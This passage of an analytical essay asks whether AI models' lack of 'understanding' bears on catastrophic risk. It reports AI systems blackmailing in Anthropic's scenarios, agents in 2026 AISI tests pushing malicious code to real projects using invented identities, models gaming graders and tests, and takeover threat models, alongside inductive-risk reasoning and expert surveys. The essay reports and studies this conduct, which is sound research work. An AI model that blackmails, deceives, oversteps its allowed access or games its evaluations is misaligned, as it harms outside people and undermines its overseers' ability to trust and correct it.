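Anthropic's researchers themselves listed the artificial features of their scenarios. They had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and had closed off the honest alternatives. In the prompts, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the board could not be reached, and the people next in line for Kyle's job agreed with him. The prompts also placed all the important facts close together, which the researchers compared to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun that appears early in a play should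 go off later. They called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived", and when they published they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

On the parrot explanation of the results, known as the Chekhov's gun problem, the models produced blackmail because the emails read like a story in which the affair had to matter. Anthropic's control runs count against the simplest version of this explanation. When the researchers removed both motives but left the sensitive information in place, no model blackmailed anyone, and in the espionage scenario one model leaked the documents in one run out of 100. But a good storyteller would also leave the affair unused if the story had no conflict, so the control runs do not show whether the models were planning or skilfully playing a role.

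Another experiment tested whether the models were just playing along. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. It stated that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs, and it committed blackmail in 55.1% of those runs. When it stated that it was in a test, the rate was 6.5%. If the model had been playing along, one would expect more blackmail when it stated that it was in a test. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrives at its output, and Anthropic warned against firm conclusions.

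### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, cited the blackmail study as an example of a wider problem. They compared research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

Those attempts seemed to succeed at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's signing could also be explained without grammar, because making signs for food more or less at random tended to bring food. One famous 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed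 after Terrace published his results.

According to Summerfield and colleagues, scheming research has repeated several of the same mistakes. It relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks proper controls, has no agreed theory of what counts as scheming, and describes models in words that imply beliefs and desires. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired an online worker and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. But a researcher had suggested the hiring website to the model and operated the browser for it.

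They also suggest a way to test whether a result is alarming only because of its cover story. Some studies tell a model to complete a task no matter what and also to shut down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Researchers could instead tell a model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. If it switches between the desserts in the same way, the original result may show only that models are inconsistent when their instructions conflict.

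The critique is fair about the blackmail study's limits. Because the scenario was designed to leave models no decent option, the study can't show how often they would behave badly in ordinary work. The charge of relying on anecdotes fits this study less well, since it reported rates for 16 models and included control runs.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to jail dissidents on stage does not predict their behavior at home. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a model's character from one role. It is less reassuring for agents, because a command to send an email sends it whether or not the model is playing a part.

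None of this supports the premise that a system needs understanding to seek power. Summerfield and colleagues say explicitly that they do not dismiss the risk, partly because a model could learn to scheme by imitation. People constantly scheme for money and power, their methods are in the training text, and a model can copy and generalise those methods as it does other kinds of planning. They argue that a model that can scheme but has no tendency to do so is much less of a worry, because people can tell it what to do.

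### Results from 2026

In July 2026, a year after this critique, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test system. The institute then reviewed 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge and found ten in which an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

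In one run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model also told the maintainer a warning was unfair. The project did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

This incident avoids some of the problems with the blackmail study because nobody scripted a convenient secret and a deadline. The agent was working on a technical task and changed its approach when a person blocked it. By Carlsmith's standard this is planning, and the agent used some knowledge of how people respond to social pressure.

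The behaviour is still limited evidence of what agents tend to do. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and it acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. We also can't infer much about how a model would handle a company's email from how it acts in a challenge that calls for hacking.

Researchers at AISI followed this up with a simulation in which other language models stood in for the internet. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that the model attempted complete attacks on outside software projects more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. It attempted them less often when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, but it did not stop. Summerfield and colleagues had asked for something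 close to this kind of variation in the instructions.

Souly and colleagues think the model may have done some of this because it knew it was in a simulation, but they remain concerned. It is also unclear why some models behave well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

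The 2026 results make it hard to argue that language models cannot plan around a person who stands in their way, though they don't show how often agents will do so in ordinary use.

### The best case for the premise

A defender of the premise can accept these results but point out that the plans were short. Pressuring one programmer is far easier than taking power from people who resist and then keeping it. A takeover might involve hundreds of steps in a world with no list of legal moves, and errors add up quickly.

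Suppose that a plan has n steps and that each works with probability p, independently of the others. The whole plan then works with probability pⁿ. With 500 steps and a 99% chance of success at each,

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

so the plan almost always fails. Now suppose that the agent notices every failed step and can try it once more. A step fails for good only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.01² = 0.0001, and

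0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Whether a system without understanding can be dangerous depends almost entirely on whether it can notice its mistakes and try again. In programming it often can, because a faulty program usually crashes or fails its tests, and the system can then fix it. This is harder in politics, where an official who sees through a lie may keep quiet about it and a failed attempt to seize power puts everyone on guard. To succeed there, a system would have to get most steps right the first time, which requires the knowledge of people and institutions that critics say language models lack.

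Summerfield and colleagues cite an estimate from early 2025 that the length of task AI systems can complete on their own was doubling every seven months. At that rate, AI systems would go from tasks that take a person a working day to tasks that take a working year in about eight doublings, or a little under five years. The estimate came mainly from software tasks, where feedback is good, so it may not apply to politics.

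The second part of the case is that the failures observed so far look like confusion. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the technical limits others treat as early signs of a dangerous agent are ordinary products of statistics and design. In his view, a model that invents a fact has completed a pattern too confidently, without intending to deceive anyone, and a model that flatters its users is too deferential, which would be odd behavior for an agent seeking power. He adds that by November 2025 nobody had observed an AI with strategic awareness of its own, or one that kept improving itself without human help.

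Some behaviour from 2026 fits this reading. Souly and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission to go beyond its task and then treated an automated message as approval. The message could have been a pretext, but the model could also have misread it.

El Louadi is right that invented facts are not evidence of strategy. His point about flattery is weaker. Models flatter because human raters tend to score flattering answers highly, so training has taught them to pursue the score instead of what the developers wanted, which is the first step of the power-seeking argument. That argument does not require consciousness, so it is not rebutted by his conclusion that no limitation of current models points to the emergence of an "alien consciousness". His evidence also predates the GitHub incident and the break-in at Hugging Face.

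The argument from long plans is stronger, and nothing that happened in 2026 refutes it. But it supports a narrower claim than people usually make with the premise. It gives a reason to think present models would fail at a takeover, not that they would never attempt part of one. Agents are also easy to copy, as OpenAI showed when it ran about 1,200 at once. A thousand copies can make a thousand first attempts, although each failure might alert the people opposing them.

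### Unreliable systems with power

Even if language models don't understand what they say, they may still be dangerous. Marcus argues that an unreliable system can cause a catastrophe if people give it enough power. If a military gave an AI system control of some of its missiles, and the system misread a flock of birds as an attack, it could start a war without wanting anything. The failures that El Louadi finds reassuring, such as confidently invented facts, would make this more likely.

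Carlsmith suggests that such dangers are easier to manage, because a system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows and won't resist when people try to stop it. People should therefore usually notice and correct the problem before it threatens everyone. This reasoning applies well to a bank whose lending software goes wrong over several months, but poorly to missiles, because the harm may be complete before anyone can intervene.

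Marcus's argument therefore supports concern about mass death much more than concern about a permanent loss of human control. It also implies that an executive who reassures legislators by saying an agent understands nothing has given them a good reason to keep the agent away from power stations and weapons. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from its experiments. It advised companies to require human approval for actions with irreversible consequences, and to be careful about giving a model both a lot of information and the power to act unmonitored.

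### Learning to game the grader

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, worries about AI systems that pursue goals. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems that pursue goals would "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. The definition mentions goals and control, but not understanding.

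Christiano's explanation begins with the difference between scoring well and actually helping. According to Field's (2026) summary of the lecture in *'Sock puppets'*, systems learn to game the grading as they become more complex. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in another of the lectures that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

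An invented example shows how training can teach a model to game a test, even if the model has no concept of cheating. Suppose that developers give a coding model one point whenever its program passes a set of tests. An honest program passes 60% of the time. A program that recognises the test questions and returns stored answers passes 95% of the time. Training strengthens whatever earns more points, so the trick wins. Now suppose that reviewers catch the trick with probability c and award nothing when they do. Honest work earns more only if

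0.95 × (1 − c) < 0.60

which means that c must be above about 0.37. Reviewers who catch half of all crude tricks make crude tricks unprofitable. But a subtler trick that they catch only a quarter of the time still earns 0.71 points on average, which is more than honest work earns.

Finding the crude trick takes no more insight than bacteria need to become resistant to a drug. Finding subtler ones takes skill, so a model with more functional understanding can game a better grader. Christiano's argument fits the premise in this respect, because greater understanding makes a model more dangerous. But according to the argument, a model can pursue something other than what people want without understanding what they want or caring about it.

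There is good evidence that models game their tasks. o3 tried to rewrite the chess position, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a test score. A takeover would require much more than this, and Christiano's estimates of the risk are personal judgements. Wells reports that Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders to help with the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

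Christiano's forecast is about systems much better than humans at almost everything, which he thinks developers might build within a year. Pointing out what today's models fail to understand does not answer it. A critic would have to argue that such systems will take much longer to build, or that developers will know by then how to train them to do what people want.

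## How sure one must be before relying on the claim

Nobody has settled whether language models understand, so anyone who answers a warning about catastrophic AI risk by saying that the models don't understand could be wrong. Philosophers of science have studied how much evidence a person needs in that position, and they call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk". The more harm a mistake would do, the surer one should be before relying on the claim.

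### Drugs, belt buckles and rat livers

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid moral judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and this depends "on how serious a mistake would be". Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand much stronger evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had been that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was sure enough.

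Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found the same kind of decision earlier in research, before anyone accepts or rejects a hypothesis. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists later re-examined the liver slides twice and counted different numbers of tumours. The second time, in 1990, seven pathologists working at the paper industry's request could not agree and settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count. Counting every borderline case as cancer may burden industry with needless rules, while counting none may endanger the public.

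Douglas allows values only an indirect role, in which they can affect how much evidence a person should demand but are not evidence themselves. A pathologist, for example, must not judge a liver healthy because a client wants it to be. Likewise, an AI company may demand stronger evidence for one use of a claim than for another, but its sales are not evidence of whether its models understand.

### Jeffrey's reply

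Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a laboratory finds that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer of this than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. Reporting a probability lets both decide for themselves, whereas declaring the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly.

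Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, which could also be a mistake. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept such hypotheses either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

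Douglas adds that people who receive only the final figure cannot see the judgements behind it, such as how the pathologists classified borderline livers. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele also defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, whatever form their reports take.

Even if Jeffrey was wrong about scientists, his proposal is a useful check on executives. An executive who followed it would tell customers and legislators the same probability that models understand, and would use "understand" in the same sense with both. They might still have good reasons to act on it differently, because they have different things to lose.

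### The threshold

Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Relying on the claim when it is false costs L, and declining to rely on it when it is true costs C. The other two outcomes cost nothing. The expected cost of relying on the claim is (1 − p)L, and the expected cost of declining is pC. Relying on it is better when

(1 − p)L < pC

L < p(L + C)

p > L/(L + C)

This follows from the rule Jeffrey used, which is to choose the action with the best expected result. In one of his examples, a skater thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break, so p = 0.8. If getting wet is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, the threshold is 0.5 and the skater should try the ice. If getting wet were nine times as bad, the threshold would be 0.9 and the skater should stay on the shore, even though p is still 0.8.

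### A product and a catastrophe

The costs in the next two cases are invented for illustration. In both, p is the probability that models do not understand.

Suppose a company wants to sell a legal assistant on the assumption that models understand. If selling it when they don't would cost as much as holding it back when they do, the threshold is 0.5. The company should therefore sell only if the probability that models understand, 1 − p, is greater than 0.5, which means p < 0.5.

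The same company wants legislators to dismiss a warning of catastrophe because models do not understand. Suppose that wrongly dismissing the warning would cost 99 times as much as wrongly heeding it. Legislators should then dismiss it on this ground only if

p > 99/(99 + 1) = 0.99

| Probability that models do not understand | Sell the product as one that understands? | Dismiss the warning because models do not understand? |
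|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | No | No |
| Above 0.99 | No | Yes |

No probability that models lack understanding justifies both dismissing warnings of catastrophe and buying an AI assistant. Different stakes can justify relying on a claim for one purpose but not another. Someone who is 70% sure that models do not understand can sensibly refuse to buy the assistant and still take the warnings seriously. Someone who uses the claim selectively does the reverse, relying on it where a mistake would do the most harm and rejecting it where a mistake would do less.

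It can still be reasonable to act on two incompatible assumptions. A traveller who doesn't know what the weather will be may pack both sunglasses and an umbrella, because carrying either one needlessly costs very little. Let s be the threshold for selling the product and d the threshold for dismissing the warning. The company can do both if 1 − p > s and p > d, and some value of p meets both conditions only if

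s + d < 1

In the example, s + d = 0.5 + 0.99 = 1.49. The conflict also depends on "understand" meaning the same thing to both audiences, because the probabilities of two different claims need not add up to 1.

### How much discount removes the conflict

The figure of 99 is too high if it represents the full harm of a catastrophe, because models could understand a great deal and still not cause one. Let K be the harm of the catastrophe, and let r be how much dismissing the warning would raise the catastrophe's probability if models do understand. Then L = rK. The value of r is low if a catastrophe is unlikely anyway, or if the precautions would not prevent it. With K fixed at 99C, the threshold falls as r falls, as follows.

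| r | L | How probable the no-understanding claim must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99C | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9.9C | 0.91 |
| 0.03 | 2.97C | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.99C | 0.497 |
| 0.0038 | 0.38C | 0.27 |

The conflict disappears when L is less than C, which happens when r is below 1/99, or about 1%. For example, if r is 0.0038, any p between 0.27 and 0.5 justifies both selling the product and dismissing the warning. On these figures, the selective position is defensible only for someone who discounts the harm by about 99% or more.

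Forecasters disagree about whether the risk is that low. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median for "superforecasters", people with good records of predicting other events, was 0.38%. The conflict remains if r is the experts' figure but disappears if r is the superforecasters'. Both figures are only rough substitutes for r. The forecasters did not assume that models understand, an assumption that would probably have raised their estimates, and they did not estimate how much precautions would help. They also made their forecasts years before the agents of 2026.

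The result depends just as much on K. If a catastrophe were 10,000 times as bad as the cost of the precautions, r would have to be below 1 in 10,000 to remove the conflict. Even 10,000 looks low if the catastrophe is human extinction and the precaution is a safety test.

The formula also treats dismissing the warning as harmless if models do not understand. Marcus's example of a military system that mistakes birds for missiles suggests otherwise. Let H be the expected harm of dismissing the warning in that case. The threshold becomes

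p > L/(L + C − H)

If H is as large as C, the threshold reaches 1, and even certainty that models do not understand would not justify dismissing the warning.

### The cost of needless regulation

The more harm needless regulation would do, the less sure one must be of the claim before relying on it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that this harm could be very large. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is not a normal technology.

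One of their examples is encryption software. The US government restricted its export, proposed that all such software include a way in for the authorities, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits on who may have powerful AI to keep eroding. Limits on nuclear weapons are partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, but AI has no such physical bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep the limits in place, governments would need ever stricter controls on what companies release and researchers publish.

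They also argue that such limits could increase the danger. If a few companies controlled all powerful AI, many products would share the same weaknesses, and people defending computer systems could lose access to tools that attackers would build anyway. Part of the harm counted in L would then also count in C.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to C, so multiplying C by ten lowers it from 0.99 to 0.91, just as dividing r by ten does. C varies widely between policies. If the warning were mistaken, stopping AI development would cost an enormous amount, while making companies report serious incidents would cost little. Someone could therefore be sure enough of the no-understanding claim to oppose stopping development, but not to oppose mandatory reporting.

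Narayanan and Kapoor support several measures that impose little burden, including incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster AI progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, endorses many of the same measures in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025).

### Who has to prove what

Many sceptics hold that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to prove it. Narayanan and Kapoor defend a more careful version of this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, because a government should not restrict it on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Insurers can justify a probability from past accidents, and poker players can calculate one from the rules, but neither method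 works for extinction by AI.

A forecaster's record on other questions does not help much in judging their estimate of a rare catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet a standard scoring rule would need about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

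Some people who warn of catastrophe accept part of this criticism. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some of the loudest voices in 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that the principle about reasonable people would invalidate many existing laws. He points out that governments already act on climate change and pandemics with only rough estimates of the risk. For uncertain catastrophes, he recommends "maximin", choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. As long as L is greater than C, this rule allows people to dismiss a warning only if they are completely certain it is false.

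Jeffrey criticised a rule closely related to maximin in 1956, because a person who always follows it acts as if nature were a malevolent opponent. He conceded that some decisions call for the greatest caution, but gave no way to identify them. Decisions about catastrophic AI risk are plausibly among them. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions could themselves contribute to a catastrophe, regulating also has a terrible worst outcome, and maximin no longer clearly favours it.

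The AI Futures Project objects to treating deep uncertainty as a reason to act as if one were certain of safety. It recalls that in early March 2020 some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about. One example chosen in hindsight does not show how often such warnings come true, and the group itself mentions a 1910 scare over Halley's Comet that came to nothing. But its objection to acting on uncertainty as if it were certainty of safety is still logically sound.

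Anyone who uses the no-understanding claim to dismiss risk has to support it. A legislator who wants to license AI models should justify that to companies, but an executive who tells the legislator not to worry because models do not understand also needs evidence. Even if nobody can justify a 10% estimate of catastrophe, it doesn't follow that anybody can justify being 99% sure that models lack understanding. The executive could instead argue only that the case for a licence is too weak, which requires no opinion about understanding.

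### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Some people consider extinction almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. As K grows, the threshold approaches 1 however small r is, so no ordinary evidence would justify dismissing the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational because the stakes are infinite. Jeffrey found the same pattern in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends inquiry even though it may fail. Jeffrey calculated that if knowledge is valuable enough, inquiry is worthwhile even when the chance of success is only 0.001.

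There is a good objection to letting minute chances of catastrophe govern policy, which is that this reasoning supports too much. It would make an alien invasion an urgent problem for governments. It could also support opposite policies on AI, since slowing AI down has some minute chance of preventing a discovery that would have saved humanity from an asteroid.

But a risk of 3% or 10% is not tiny, and people insure their houses against much less likely losses. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody can support such figures. Because even a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify drastic measures, they argue that governments should not act on a number without a sound basis. A low estimate, such as Huang's 0%, also needs a sound basis, so someone who sets r below 1% to defend the selective position has to supply one.

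### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but took decades to do so because organisations had to redesign their work around them. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

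The AI Futures Project doubts that speculative risks are a distinct category. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nuclear war is not speculative in their sense, but forecasters disagree widely about that too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Either way, astronomers responded to the asteroid YR4 by measuring it again. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of AI policy, which is sensible for anyone whose p falls between the two thresholds.

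*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) makes a case for safety that does not rely on the no-understanding claim. In terms of the threshold, it is an argument that r is low. The guide says that rapid progress in AI's abilities would not refute its view, because the limits on AI's power should lie outside the system. It predicts that companies will test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with major ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important.

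Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger than the claim that models only guess words, but the events of 2026 count against part of it. The guide places the risks of AI in deployment rather than development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the failure came to light early, as the argument predicts, but only after the agents had reached an outside company. The AI Futures Project accepts that outside controls are valuable for systems near the human level but doubts that they would hold against much more capable ones. It compares them to ordinary computer security, which stops common criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. A company that adopts the argument therefore has to show that its controls work and retest them whenever its models improve.

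## Why people may use the claim selectively, and whether those who warn of risk do so too

A company benefits both from telling customers that its model understands and from telling legislators that it does not. A company that says both may be lying, but there are other possible explanations. Its executives may judge evidence more leniently when they like the conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. They may honestly disagree with their critics about what models can do. Or the company may look inconsistent only because different people speak for it, none of whom holds both opinions.

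### Experiments on uneven scrutiny

Motivated reasoners believe their own conclusions, unlike liars, who know that what they say is false. According to Kunda (1990), people who want to be accurate pay closer attention to the evidence and use the methods they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the methods they consider most likely to produce it.

In the best-known experiment on this, from 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper asked 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and selected 48 with firm opinions, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not, together with criticisms of both, and then rated the studies on scales from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) compared the original results with those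 of 118 people who went through the same procedure online in 2014. The table gives the average ratings of how convincing each study was.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding that it deters | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Study finding that it does not | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

In both years, each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, by between two and four points.

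Lord and his colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives people further apart. After reading the evidence, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said 1.7 points further against it. Later research has given this conclusion little support. The students were estimating their own change of mind, and according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found the effect. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Kuhn and Lao found that people only occasionally become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different mixtures of evidence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they had read. People seem to rate unwelcome evidence poorly but still learn from it.

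In a 1992 study described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They told some that the test strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so everyone saw the same thing. People for whom the unchanged strip was bad news watched it much longer before they accepted the result.

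Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested whether people deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. In one of their four studies, participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Duke Today (2014) reported that 55% of Republicans accepted the forecast when the proposed remedy was free-market innovation, compared with 22% when it was government regulation. In another study, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. The researchers said that larger samples would give a clearer picture. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* also concluded that liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to deny science that conflicts with their attitudes, so uneven scrutiny may come from either side of the argument about AI.

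Solution aversion could explain why an executive who dreads regulation doubts that AI is dangerous, but not why the executive would express that doubt by claiming that language models don't understand. Huang dismisses the warnings without making that claim.

None of these experiments tested people who build or fund AI, so applying their results to the industry means extrapolating from students, patients and voters.

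### When uneven scrutiny is reasonable

Uneven scrutiny is not always a sign of bias. If a study contradicts something you have good reason to believe, a flaw in the study may be the likeliest explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. They think that 70% of studies are sound and that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, while a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. Let S mean that a study is sound. The probability that a sound study finds no deterrence is

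0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

and the probability that it finds deterrence is 0.82. So

P(S | finds no deterrence) = (0.7 × 0.18) / (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

P(S | finds deterrence) = (0.7 × 0.82) / (0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.79

This person should have much more confidence in the study that supports their view, whatever they wish were true. Reading only the opposing study should still lower their belief in deterrence from 90% to about 72%. Reading both should leave it at 90%, because the studies are equally strong and point in opposite directions. This is close to what Guess and Coppock found: people rated unwelcome evidence harshly, but their opinions still moved in the direction of the evidence.

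The saliva test can be interpreted the same way. Most people expect to be healthy, so a test strip that indicates illness is surprising as well as unpleasant, and it is reasonable to recheck a surprising result.

This defence works for an executive who has long believed that models understand and who looks for the flaw in every study that denies it. Such an executive would find the same studies weak whether the subject was a product or an AI takeover. The defence doesn't work for selective adoption, because a single prior belief about understanding can't explain why someone's opinion of a study changes with the subject.

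A psychologist could use that difference to test directly for motivated reasoning. The psychologist would give AI developers two equally good studies, one finding that a model understands and one finding that it does not, and would tell a random half of the developers that the studies concern the quality of a product and the other half that they concern the risk of losing control of AI. Motivated reasoners would prefer the study that found understanding when told about product quality, and the other study when told about risk. Developers with an honest opinion either way would prefer the same study whichever they were told.

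### What surveys of experts show

If honest disagreement is part of the explanation, experts with nothing to sell should also disagree about whether language models understand language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports that they did. It surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models, in May and June 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 were in its target group because they had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues.

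In this group, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. The figure was 67% for models that also had access to images or other data. The question was about what models could eventually do, and the researchers deliberately left "understand" undefined. Separately, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

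Researchers who believed that text-only models could understand also tended to believe that recent progress was leading towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The correlation was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The survey paper shows the correlation between the understanding and catastrophe questions only as a shade on a colour chart. However, it lists the 20 strongest correlations between questions from different parts of the survey, the weakest of which is 0.28. This pair is not among them, so its correlation can be no stronger than about 0.28 in either direction. A researcher's opinion about understanding was therefore a poor guide to whether they found a catastrophe plausible.

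Michael and colleagues looked for answers that tended to occur together, and found that fear of catastrophe went with the beliefs that most NLP research is dubious science and that the field's future effect on the world will not be good. They called this group "deep learning pessimism". It accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers, so the pattern is weak, but it suggests that Marcus was not alone in both distrusting and fearing the technology. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post about the results, notes that respondents read the catastrophe question in very different ways. Some had in mind a system that launches weapons because it meets a situation unlike its training data, which requires no power-seeking.

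The survey gives little sign that working in industry shapes opinions about understanding. About 22% of respondents worked in industry, and they did differ from academics on a question that bore on their employers' reputation. Of those in industry, 58% thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 82% of academics. But none of the ten strongest links between respondents' backgrounds and their answers, the weakest of which is 0.19, is between working in industry and opinions about understanding or catastrophe, so any such link must be weak.

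These results come from only about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified, and Americans and Twitter users were probably overrepresented. The respondents were researchers rather than executives, and four years of progress may have changed their minds. Because the survey asked each person about understanding only once, it also can't show whether anyone gives different answers to different audiences.

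A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), directly compared AI experts in different jobs. The 111 experts rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The author, Severin Field, was a fellow of a Cambridge programme in AI safety. The table gives average ratings.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
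| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

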